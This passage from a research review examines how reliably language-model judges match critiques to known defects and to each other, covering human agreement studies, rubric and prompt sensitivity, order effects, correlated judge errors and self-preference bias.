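Matching also caused errors. The most common one was a comment that people labelled as a hit and the judge labelled as a valid suggestion. This fits the main results, in which three judges scored the same comments. For eight of the nine critics, the detection rate was lowest when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge. For one critic, the share of bugs counted as found was 28.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 35.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 37.4% with GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only judge that the researchers checked against people, therefore seems to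 be the strictest of the three.

The 60 comments were probably not typical of the full set. The judge used its three labels almost equally often on them, so it counted at least a fifth as hits. The full set contains about 1,600 comments, and the judge found that this critic had caught about a third of the 174 bugs. If each detected bug received one matching comment, only 3.5% of all comments would be hits. The share would be higher if several comments described the same bug, but hits would probably still be much rarer than among the 60.

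### Planted statistical flaws

The highest agreement comes from a study outside code review. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether language models detect invented statistics. One claim about customer retention had a confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, which is impossible for a sample of 2,400. The models reviewed each claim on its own, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each review identified the planted flaw or only raised other concerns.

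One of the authors labelled 100 of these reviews without seeing the judge's verdicts, using the same definitions and descriptions of the flaws.

| | Author: flaw identified | Author: other concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: flaw identified** | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| **Judge: other concern** | 5 | 56 | 61 |
| **Total** | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Pradhan and Goley compared a judge's decisions about whether a review had found a known flaw with one author's decisions. Kappa and alpha were both 0.90. The judge recognised 89% of the matches that the author found, and it made no false matches. Since all five disagreements were missed matches, Pradhan and Goley regard their reported detection rates as conservative.

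Many of the 56 negative cases were probably easy, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Only three of the six versions of the claims in the sample contain a planted flaw, and reviews of the three sound versions had no such flaw to identify. Because all the models criticised every claim, "other concern" was almost automatically the right label for those reviews.

If the six versions were equally common, about 50 of the reviews concerned claims with a planted flaw. The author would have decided that 44 of those reviews identified the flaw, and the judge that 39 did, which gives a kappa of about 0.65. Only six reviews would have criticised a flawed claim for the wrong reason. A lenient judge is most likely to make a false match in these cases, but six are too few to show how often it would.

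Pradhan and Goley also had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label how other models reasoned about their sources. This task had no planted answer. On 100 examples, kappa was 0.75 for whether a model discounted a source, 0.46 for whether it questioned the source's claim, and 0.39 for whether it deferred to the source. The lower agreement may be due to vaguer labels or to the weaker judge.

### Is agreement higher when the defect is known?

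The table lists the five studies that compared a judge with people. For two of the benchmarks, the share of hits is a rough guess based on the critics' recall in the main experiments.

| Study | Size of the test | People | Did they label without seeing the verdicts? | Share of hits | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 100 reviews | 3 experts | Labelled independently | Perhaps 8–28% | 89.2–94.9% between any two evaluators |
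| *SWE-PRBench* | 30 comments | Not stated | Yes | One third, by the judge's labels | Kappa 0.75 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10% of comments | 4 developers | Not stated | Perhaps 34–63% | Weighted kappa 0.67–0.73 |
| *CR-Bench-v2* | 60 comments | 3 developers | Not stated | At least a fifth, by the judge's labels | 71.7% with the majority |
| Pradhan and Goley | 100 reviews | 1 author | Yes | 44% | Kappa 0.90 |

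In the study by Liang and colleagues, GPT-4's agreement with people on pairs of critiques from different reviews reached an alpha of .81. Only the study of planted statistical flaws reports a clearly higher figure, probably in part because some of its cases were easy. The judge and human labellers agreed poorly on *CR-Bench-v2*, even though its defects are the best defined of the four code review benchmarks.

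These studies do not establish that known defects are harder to match, because none of them gave the same judge both tasks, and they differ in subject, labels and models. Critiques of code may be harder to compare than critiques of papers, because a judge often has to work out whether two descriptions of a program's behaviour have the same cause. Two of the benchmarks also mix matching with judging whether a comment is correct. If they published a separate table for hits and all other comments, readers could see how much of the disagreement concerns matching.

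In both studies that describe the direction of the errors, the judge was mostly stricter than people. In the study by Liang and colleagues, GPT-4 was more lenient than people. If judges are typically stricter than people about known defects, published detection rates may be slightly too low.

However, these tests are too small to rule out a false-match rate high enough to matter in practice. In *CR-Bench-v2*, the tested critic wrote about nine comments per pull request, and one match is enough for a bug to count as found. Suppose a critic truly finds 25% of the bugs, and the judge recognises all of those but also falsely matches 2% of the other comments. A missed bug then has about a 17% chance of counting as found, and the reported detection rate rises to about 37%. A test with 40 non-matching comments would fail to reveal this problem about 45% of the time, because the judge would make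 no false matches.

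## How much do verdicts depend on the rubric, the prompt and the run?

Most tests of matching judges ask people which pairs of critiques match. Researchers can also create a pair with a known answer by changing one thing in a text. They can then have the judge compare the two versions several times, changing its instructions or swapping the order of the texts, and see whether the verdict changes.

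### Four edits to a hypothesis

*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on biological hypotheses that a group of AI agents had written to explain unexpected experimental findings. Counting the distinct mechanisms among the hypotheses required a rule for when two hypotheses describe the same mechanism.

Each hypothesis consists of an explanation in prose and a causal chain that runs from an initiating event through intermediate steps to the finding. For example, a drug might block the pump that clears bile acids from liver cells, so that the acids build up and the cells die. Byun and colleagues made four kinds of edit:

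- rewording the explanation and leaving the chain alone
- rewording both, with other names for the same biological entities in the chain
- replacing the initiating event, so that the drug might break down into a toxic product instead of blocking the pump, while the later steps stay the same
- replacing one intermediate step, such as inflammation in place of the build-up of acids.

A language model wrote the edits, and a program checked that each changed only the intended part of the chain. Byun and colleagues then compared three ways of deciding whether the original and edited versions describe the same mechanism: word overlap weighted toward rare words, an embedding model, and Claude Opus 4.6 with a written rubric.

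| Edit | Same mechanism under the rubric? | Word overlap: "different" | Embeddings: "different" | Claude Opus 4.6: "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation reworded | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Explanation and chain reworded | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Initiating event replaced | No | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| Intermediate step replaced | Depends on the step | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Word overlap and embeddings did badly because the edited hypothesis keeps most of the original text. Stricter cut-offs would have separated more pairs, but might also have separated some that were only reworded. On unedited pairs, any two of the three methods agreed on 85% to 89% of verdicts. Methods that usually agree on unedited pairs can therefore differ completely when an edit makes an important change.

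Byun and colleagues also gave the judge two other prompts. One contained no rubric and simply asked whether the mechanisms were the same. With this prompt, the judge said the mechanisms differed in only 38% of the pairs whose initiating event had been replaced. The other kept the full rubric but had the judge answer separate questions about the initiating event, the route and the outcome before giving its verdict, which raised the figure to 96%. The judge called every reworded pair the same under all three prompts, so the improvement did not come from a general tendency to call more pairs different.

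The 38% is not exactly an error rate, because without a rubric the judge had no way to know that a different initiating event makes a different mechanism. A reader could reasonably think that two stories about bile acids killing liver cells are the same. But the full rubric states this rule, so the 17% of pairs that the judge still called the same are mistakes.

For intermediate steps, the judge must decide whether the route is "genuinely different", but the rubric doesn't specify whether one changed step is enough. The step-by-step prompt raised the share judged different from 13% to 21%. If researchers want every changed step to count, the judge misses most of them.

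The test contained only about 125 edited pairs, a figure inferred from a separate check in which seven changed verdicts made up 5.6% of them. The percentages for replaced initiating events are all consistent with a set of 24 pairs. If the set was that size, the step-by-step prompt caught only three more than the full rubric. Chance could explain the difference between the two rubrics, but the difference between having a rubric and having none is too large for that.

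### The same test for critiques

A similar test for critiques could start from this complaint about the invented hospital paper: "The reported accuracy is too high because some patients appear in both the training data and the test data."

| Edit | Edited critique | Same issue? |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it | Records from the same person occur on both sides of the split, which flatters the model. | Yes |
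| Replace the cause | The reported accuracy is too high because the authors chose the model's settings on the test data. | No |
| Replace the consequence | The reported false-alarm rate is too low because some patients appear in both the training data and the test data. | Yes if one repair is the test; unclear if the rule compares targets |
| Ask for information instead | The paper does not say whether any patients appear in both the training data and the test data. | No under Gusev's rule; probably a partial match under Jin's |

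The critique with a different cause shares 11 of its 17 words with the original, while the reworded one shares 4 of its 16, so a measure of shared words would rank the two pairs in the wrong order. The right answer for the last two edits depends on which rule the researcher chooses. Without a rubric, the verdict depends on whichever rule the judge applies.

Byun and colleagues' findings about rubrics probably apply to critiques too, because a judge matching critiques also has to know which differences count. The percentages would probably differ, though. Critiques rarely have a labelled chain of causes, so a step-by-step rubric would be harder to write. Critiques are also shorter, so a changed defect takes up more of the text and may be easier to notice.

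The perfect score on reworded pairs also likely overstates how well a judge would recognize matching critiques. Two reviewers who notice the same defect usually differ in more than wording, since they may cite different evidence or describe the defect at different levels of detail. In Kim and colleagues' test, the judge missed 13% of the true matches. Replacing one element in an otherwise identical text produces unusually difficult non-matching pairs, so the 17% error rate is a poor estimate of how often a judge would falsely match two ordinary critiques.

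A useful test needs some edits that only reword a critique and others that change the defect it describes. A judge that always answers "match" would pass if the test used only rewordings, and one that always answers "different" would pass if it used only changed defects. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for testing model judges, therefore pairs paraphrases that preserve a text's meaning with edits that reverse it.

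*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go further than their evidence, and found that they were much better at ignoring harmless edits than at responding to edits that mattered. Three people decided which edits made a claim go further, without knowing which version was the original. The researchers set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of those edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of them.

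The judges were worst at noticing when an edit removed a hedge such as "may", catching 21% of these edits. This could matter for critiques, since "the test set may be too small" and "the test set is too small" can call for different replies. However, most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and they graded each claim separately. A matching judge sees both texts at once, which should make changes easier to spot.

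The study also shows why people should check a model's edits. In an early batch of supposedly harmless edits, the model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known". The annotators judged that 31 of the 46 edits changed how much the sentence claimed. Byun and colleagues' program checked the causal chain, but no biologist checked that the reworded explanations still meant the same thing.

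### Changing the instructions

Rewording the prompt can change verdicts even when the rule stays the same. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this with 25 judges and 880 items. One pair of prompts asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and both called for a yes-or-no answer. Each judge also answered the same prompt twice, so that the researchers could subtract its ordinary inconsistency from the effect of the new wording.

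Rewording the prompt reduced agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, by about 6 points when they judged factual accuracy, and by 3 to 5 points when they chose the better of two texts. Matching is usually a choice between two labels, so the smaller losses are probably a better guide to how much rewording would affect it. Some newer models were more stable; Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, lost 1.6 points on factual accuracy. Bellibatlu and colleagues did not have anyone independently confirm that the prompts in each pair meant exactly the same thing, so slight differences in meaning may explain part of the effect.

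Because true matches are usually rare, even a small shift towards "match" verdicts can inflate the match rate. Repeating the same prompt might not reveal such a shift. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two equivalent prompts 20 times each on ten questions, and for several questions the majority verdict still depended on the wording.

Models also use the same scale differently when a prompt asks for a similarity score. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, had seven models rate the similarity of two texts from 0 to 100. For a sentence and its negation, the average score ranged from 18 with GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 with GPT-5.6 Sol. When one sentence in a document of 15 to 19 sentences was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol scored the pair 90 or more in 99% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 16%.

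The rubric also affected the scores. Gemma's average score for documents with one negated sentence was 81 under the original prompt, 91 without the descriptions of the score bands, and 64 with a rubric that emphasised equivalence over shared topic. A cut-off such as the 7 that Liang and colleagues used for GPT-4 may therefore not suit another model or rubric.

Judges also don't always follow a written criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and answers fixed but reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA, two families of open models. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. The judges may have relied on their general impression of the answer. A model judging whether two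 critiques match could similarly use its own idea of similarity when the rubric asks for something stricter.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that a substantially restructured prompt is in effect a new measuring instrument, which researchers should validate separately. Good results with one prompt for matching critiques are therefore only weak evidence about another prompt, even with the same model.

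### Repeated runs and reversed order

How much a judge's verdicts vary between identical runs depends on the model, the task and the sampling settings. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three open models and found them less consistent when choosing the better of two conversations than when checking summaries. On the conversations, agreement between each model's own runs had an alpha of only 0.27 to 0.56. Giving the models examples or asking them to reason step by step did not make them more consistent on the summaries.

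Those models are now old, and other judges have been far more stable. With sampling turned off, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdicts when Byun and colleagues repeated its prompts. Jin's two audit runs also agreed almost perfectly.

But a judge that gives the same verdict on every run can still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with sampling turned off. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far each judge's choices departed from an even split between the two positions. Qwen 3 8B had a consistency of 0.992 between runs, yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.988 and favoured one position about 62% of the time. On a benchmark with objectively correct answers, Qwen 3 8B's kappa was only 0.29. Claude Opus 4.6,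 by contrast, departed from an even split by less than half a percentage point and had a kappa of 0.88 on the same benchmark.

A judge matching critiques does not pick a winner, so it cannot favour the critique in one position in quite this way. The order of two critiques should not affect whether they raise the same issue. If reversing them changes the verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, although the reversal does not show which.

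Byun and colleagues found that reversing the order of the two critiques changed 3% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on 180 unedited pairs and 5.6% on the edited ones. A better rubric did not remove the effect. The rate on edited pairs was the same under all three prompts, although the affected pairs were largely different. They also asked the judge about each pair three times, reversing the order once, and took the majority verdict. This could not correct the effect either, because repeating the same order never changed a verdict, so the majority would always match the verdict from the unreversed order. Running each order once would take two queries instead of three and catch these cases, and a person could then resolve the disagreements.

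Reversing the order of the critiques is less informative when the question is directional, such as whether an AI critique covers everything in a reference critique. Reversing them then changes the question, so the correct verdict may also change if one critique is narrow and the other combines several issues.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Byun and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 repeat the comparison of unedited hypotheses. Any two of the three judges agreed on 96% to 98% of pairs, with kappas of 0.86 to 0.94. The verdicts do not depend much on which of these models applies the rubric, but all three could make the same errors.

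*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often this happens on a task close to matching. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if they had made their mistakes independently. When all nine gave the same label, it was correct 90.9% of the time.

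Kohli summarises such overlap as an effective number of independent judges. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, compared with 5.8 for the human annotators. Some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

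Stronger models make fewer errors, but their errors can overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. The three were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges were each right 92% of the time and their errors were independent, fewer than 1% of the verdicts they agreed on would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, about 5% would be wrong, compared with 8% for a single judge.

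Adding judges with different weaknesses doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five weaker open ones, the errors were much less correlated, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. Judges with correlated errors can still be the most accurate available, but their agreement cannot replace a comparison with human labels or known defects.

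A bias that all the judges share is especially hard to find by comparing them with each other. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), three model judges rated 2,500 responses by 25 models, and 151 people rated 300 of the same responses. Among other things, they rated verbosity, meaning the use of disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers. Averaged for each of the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of .87 with word count, compared with only .44 for the human ratings. The judges may have been using length as a proxy for unnecessary material.

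The gap shrinks when we correct for noise in the human ratings, which weakens their correlation with length. The ratings' reliability was only .31, and dividing .44 by the square root of .31 gives about .79, so the people may have tracked length nearly as closely as the judges did. In Norman and colleagues' study, length had almost no effect. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was below .011 for all 21 judges. The effect of length seems to depend on what the judge has to decide.

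A model might credit a long critique with more matches because it mentions more things. Researchers could test this by adding background to a critique, but no new complaint, and checking whether its match rate rises. Asking another model to confirm the matches would not reveal the problem if that model had the same tendency.

### People need explicit rules too

Human coders also disagree when the rules are vague, so sensitivity to instructions is not by itself a reason to prefer people to models. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a study in which experts rated summaries for qualities such as coherence and relevance. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa, rose from .41 in the first round of annotation to .71 in the second.

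Annotators can disagree when a rubric lacks a rule they need. Chen and colleagues' codebook had no rule on whether describing something more precisely, for instance by adding a short explanation after a name, changes what a sentence claims. In one batch of 46 edits, one annotator thought the claim had changed in 32 cases, while the other two almost never thought so. The same annotator agreed with the others on 88% of the main set, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The researchers excluded these edits because they could not establish a right answer.

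Byun and colleagues' results, and the drop in errors Jin saw after adding contrasting examples of bundled critiques, suggest that explicit rules help models in much the same way. A matching rubric should therefore settle the cases on which reasonable people would differ, such as whether two different missing baselines are one issue and whether asking for a number is the same as criticising it.

More structure does not always help, though. To measure similarity more objectively, Aksoy and colleagues had Gemma break each document into short statements of who did what, and a program then counted the statements two documents shared. Gemma often extracted different statements from the same text, so identical documents scored only 58 out of 100 on average. An altered document scored higher than an identical one of the same length in 37% to 41% of comparisons. A step-by-step matching prompt could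 fail similarly if the judge describes the same critique differently each time. Pairing some critiques with exact copies of themselves is an easy first check for this.

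## Does self-preference affect matching?

A judge's errors may also depend on which model wrote the text it reads. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour output from itself or its model family more than the quality of that output justifies. Almost all the evidence for it comes from quality judgments, where a judge scores answers or picks the better one. If it also affects matching, a benchmark that uses one company's model as the judge could overstate the recall of that company's critic.

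### Self-preference in quality judgments

Self-preference is hard to measure mainly because a model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified preference from bias. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified. Judges preferred their own wrong answers mainly on questions they were bad at answering, and did so less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

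A judge that cannot tell which answer is right may pick its own by chance, and a simple count would treat this as self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeats four well-known studies with a control for this uncertainty. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported values were no longer statistically significant.

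Another solution is to hold the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four families answer 620 medical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. If $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, with 1 as the best, the bias of judge $j$ is

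$$D_j=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j}r_{kj}-r_{jj}$$

A positive value means the judge ranks its own answer higher than the other seven judges do. All eight judges had positive values, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an average of 1.22.

Measuring self-preference by win rate would have given different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges already placed that answer about second on average, so self-preference could raise it by only about one place. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competing answers, so it would have looked unbiased.

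Hiding the models' names did not reduce the average bias, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown on 200 of the questions. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. Comparing rankings of the same answer controls for its general quality, but not for differences in taste. A model that favors thorough answers will probably write them and rank them highly, even if it does not favor its own work as such. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear whether the judges' rankings of their own answers were further from expert opinion than the outside rankings.

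*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges prefer answers from their own model family. Judges from four families of open models compared answers from all four, but never judged answers they had written themselves. Across 9,312 judgments, answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other judges (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

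Their data also show that a simple comparison can badly misjudge self-preference. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, the Qwen judge appeared biased by 16 points and the Yi judge hardly at all, but Qwen had written the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, both families gained 7.6 points from their own judge. These were older models, and reversing the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, so the exact size of the effect may not apply to current judges.

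Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that some models favour their own answers while others are biased against them. They paired answers that two separate judges had scored almost equally, then measured how often each of 20 models chose its own. Their baseline was the model's choices between two answers by other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed little bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 31 points more often than the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 23 points less often.

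The negative results are harder to interpret than the positive results of Ansari and colleagues, because the baseline does not show how other judges would have treated the same pairs. If most judges would also have passed over Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, the result reflects the answers rather than how the model treats its own work. The scores from the two judges that rated quality had a correlation of only 0.66, so some of the pairs were probably unequal in quality. Yang and colleagues also had the more biased models compare answers on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and take a majority vote, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

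### Possible causes

A judge may prefer text from its own family because that text is more familiar, meaning that the judge assigns it a higher probability. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) that they assigned text from other families. Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the effect, but the analysis cannot show that it is the cause.

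The judge may also recognise its own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested judges on material with no writing style to recognise in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then scored their own and one another's selections. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average. After controls for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the advantage was 0.003 points on a 7-point scale, excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With those judges included, it was 0.18, but a statistical model that allowed the effect to differ between judges found no significant self-preference.

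Labelling a selection as the judge's own rather than another model's raised its score by 0.43 points, whichever model had made it. Chae and colleagues conclude that familiarity was not an important cause in this setting, since each model's selections followed a recognisable pattern. But every judge read the same prewritten sentences, so the experiment could not test whether familiar wording creates a preference. Critiques differ in wording, so familiar wording could still cause self-preference in matching.

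A judge from a different company is not necessarily neutral, because shared training material could also give it the same habits as another model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists "preference leakage" among the proposed factors. This is bias that arises when a judge is related to the source of another model's training data. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging, but warns that overlapping training data could preserve the bias.

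### Can there be self-preference without a winner?

A matching judge does not choose between two critiques, so it cannot prefer its own in the usual sense. But it could still favour an AI critic when comparing its critique with a reference, because a match raises the critic's recall. A judge that can identify the reference could accept matches too readily when the critic's writing resembles its own. When neither text is a reference, it is less clear what favouritism would mean.

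Familiarity could still affect accuracy. A judge may understand an unusual phrase better if its own family tends to use it, and so miss fewer true matches. But it may also notice finer differences in familiar text and reject more pairs. Two models from the same family may also divide a complex complaint into the same issues, which would make their critiques match more easily even if the judge has no preference for either.

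The closest evidence comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested judges that answer yes-or-no questions about a single response. Ansari and colleagues report its finding that self-preference persisted even with fully objective criteria, so a judge can show the bias without choosing between responses.

A small test in *CodeAlignBench* (2025) gives less cause for concern. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each judged whether code by Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed instructions. In one of four settings, Claude Sonnet 4's lead over Gemini was 7.3 points larger when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge than when GPT-5 was, but in the other three it was 0.4 to 3.4 points smaller. The average difference was half a point in Claude Sonnet 4's own favour. The published table gives no confidence intervals, so the large difference could be due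 to chance.

### Three routes into a matching score

In critique matching, the judge can share a model family with the critic, the model that wrote the references, or the model that split the reviews into critiques. The table shows the effects on the assumption that familiar text makes a judge more likely to report a match. If familiar text makes the judge stricter, the effects reverse.

| The judge shares a family with | Effect on recall | Effect on overlap |
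|---|---|---|
| The critic | Too high for that critic, which can change the ranking of critics | Too high for pairs that include one of that critic's reviews |
| The reference writer | Too high for all critics, especially those with similar wording | None, unless one of the reviews is the reference |
| The splitter | Too high for all critics if the splitter rewrites their critiques | Too high for all pairs, including two human reviews |

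If a judge's error rates differ even modestly between related and unrelated critics, the comparison between those critics can be biased. Suppose two critics each find 40 of 100 known issues, and only one comes from the judge's model family. The judge recognises 85% of the unrelated critic's true matches and falsely credits it with 5% of the issues it missed, so its reported recall is 37%. If the rates are 90% and 10% for the related critic, its reported recall is 42%, five points higher even though both critics found the same number of issues.

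*CR-Bench-v2* used one Claude model to write the bug descriptions and another as the main judge, so the judge may have been lenient towards descriptions from its own model family. But that judge was usually the strictest of the three tested, so any such leniency was probably weaker than its general strictness. Measuring the leniency would require having other models describe the same bugs.

The splitter matters most when it also rewrites the critiques. In Gusev's study, GPT-6 Luna summarized each critique in at most 25 words and then grouped the summaries. The judge therefore read only its own wording, even when it compared critiques from two human reviewers. This should reduce any advantage that comes from a reviewer's style.

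Gusev's checks suggest that the splitting step affects the results more than the grouping step. Pairs of reviews flagged as model-written differed in overlap from unflagged pairs by about 7 points, and this gap barely changed when other models grouped GPT-6 Luna's summaries. When each model also did its own splitting, the gap ranged from 4.2 to 10.0 points. The confidence intervals are wide, so some of this spread could be noise. The spread also does not show self-preference, because each model grouped only its own summaries or GPT-6 Luna's.

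### What the matching studies can tell us

Kim and colleagues found no systematic difference in accuracy between judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This doesn't rule out self-preference, because the AI critiques in their test came from the same three companies. If each judge favoured its own company's critiques to the same degree, the judges could have the same overall accuracy but make mistakes on different pairs.

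The test was also too small to detect a modest bias. If the three AI reviewers contributed equally to the 79 pairs with one human and one AI critique, only about 26 pairs included a critique from the judge's own model family. A 10-point change in accuracy on those pairs would affect two or three verdicts. Sorting the existing verdicts by critic and judge would be an easy first check, but it could reveal only a large effect.

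Gusev provides a better test of whether writing style affects matching. GPT-6 Luna rewrote two human reviews for each of 600 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It produced two versions of each review, one with polished language and one written from an outline of the reviewer's points. It then split and grouped the rewritten reviews as it had the originals. Polishing raised the overlap between a paper's two reviews by 0.5 percentage points, and rewriting from an outline raised it by 0.9.

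Neither increase is clearly different from zero, and both are smaller than the difference Gusev wanted to explain. In the full ICLR data, two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped by 3.0 points more than two unflagged ones in 2024–2025, and by 4.5 points more in 2026–2027. Style therefore probably explains only a small part of that difference. But the standard error for outline rewriting is 0.8 points, so an effect of up to about 2.5 points is plausible, which would be most of the 2024–2025 difference.

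The experiment also partly tests self-preference, because Kimi K3.1 Pro rewrote reviews of 600 ICLR papers in the same two ways while GPT-6 Luna remained the judge. Overlap rose by 0.8 points after Kimi's polishing and 1.2 points after its outline rewriting. These increases are slightly larger than those for GPT-6 Luna's own rewrites, so there is no sign that the judge matched its own writing more easily. However, a rough calculation from the standard errors doesn't rule out an advantage of about 1.5 points.

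This result may not apply to every matching judge, for two reasons. First, rewriting changed some of the content. When GPT-6 Luna compared the original reviews with the rewritten ones, it found 94.7% of the original critiques after polishing but only 86.2% after outline rewriting. The loss of critiques could have hidden part of an increase in overlap. Second, the grouping model saw only short summaries, which left out much of the reviewers' style, whereas the judge that Kim and colleagues used read the original critiques.

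### Are AI reviews just easier to match?

One of Kim and colleagues' main findings is that AI reviewers overlap with each other far more than human reviewers do, but differences in how the critiques were written could have inflated this gap. They instructed all three AI reviewers to use the same format, with a main claim followed by quotations and comments. Human reviewers wrote in their own styles and often left context unstated. The judge could therefore have missed more true matches between human critiques, or found more false ones between AI critiques.

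Neither error is likely to explain the whole gap. The judge marked 6.0% of critique pairs from two people as matches. The true match rate for these pairs could equal the 20.9% estimated for pairs from two AI models only if the judge detected at most 29% of their true matches. It detected 87.1% on the labelled set. If it detected 60% of the true matches in the human pairs and made no false matches, their true match rate would be 10%, about half the AI rate.

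If the judge's false-match rate for AI critiques were 9%, the top of the plausible range, the corrected match rate for two AI models would fall from 20.9% to about 15%. False matches could therefore make the gap look much larger than it is, but a substantial gap would probably remain.

The scientists in the study also noticed the repetition without help from the judge. Of their 260 comments on the weaknesses of AI reviewers, 28 concerned redundancy among the three. But people can also merge critiques too readily. One paper claimed that its model for predicting forces between atoms needed far less training data than a competitor. One AI reviewer objected that the test data might be too similar to the training data. Another asked for results at several training set sizes, and the third wanted the competitor trained on the same small sample. A scientist called the points "very similar", and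 Kim and colleagues describe the underlying concern as identical. Under a repair rule, the first objection is a separate issue, because training the competitor on less data would not make the test data more independent of the training data.

Review length explains another part of the gap. Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five critiques, while human reviews averaged 8.8. The corrected match rates imply about 3.7 matching pairs of critiques between two AI reviews of the same paper, and roughly three between two human reviews. These counts are fairly close, but the AI match rate is much higher because two AI reviews have far fewer pairs of critiques to compare. An AI reviewer limited to five points may also choose the most obvious ones, which would increase the real overlap.

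### A test that would separate the explanations

None of these matching studies tests every combination of judge family and critic family. Two searches of recent preprints found no direct test of self-preference in matching. Such a test would need critics from at least two model families, judges from the same families, and pairs of critiques that people had labelled without knowing who wrote them. Every judge would then decide whether the critiques in each pair raise the same issue.

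The invented table shows the recall that two judges report for two critics.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 50% | 40% |
| **Judge B** | 44% | 38% |

Judge B gives its own critic a lower recall than critic A, so it seems to have no self-preference. But judge A also gives critic A the higher recall, which suggests that critic A is better. Judge A is also more lenient with both critics. To remove both effects, let $m_{jc}$ be the recall that judge $j$ reports for critic $c$ and calculate

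$$\Delta=\frac{(m_{AA}-m_{BA})-(m_{AB}-m_{BB})}{2}$$

On average, each critic gains $(6-2)/2 = 2$ points when the judge comes from its own family, after allowing for the critics' quality and the judges' leniency. Comparing judges on the same critic, as Awuni and colleagues did, would not be enough here, because a matching judge can be lenient to every critic. In their study, no judge could be lenient to every answer, since each vote for one was a vote against another.

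With more families, researchers could estimate the same interaction from individual verdicts:

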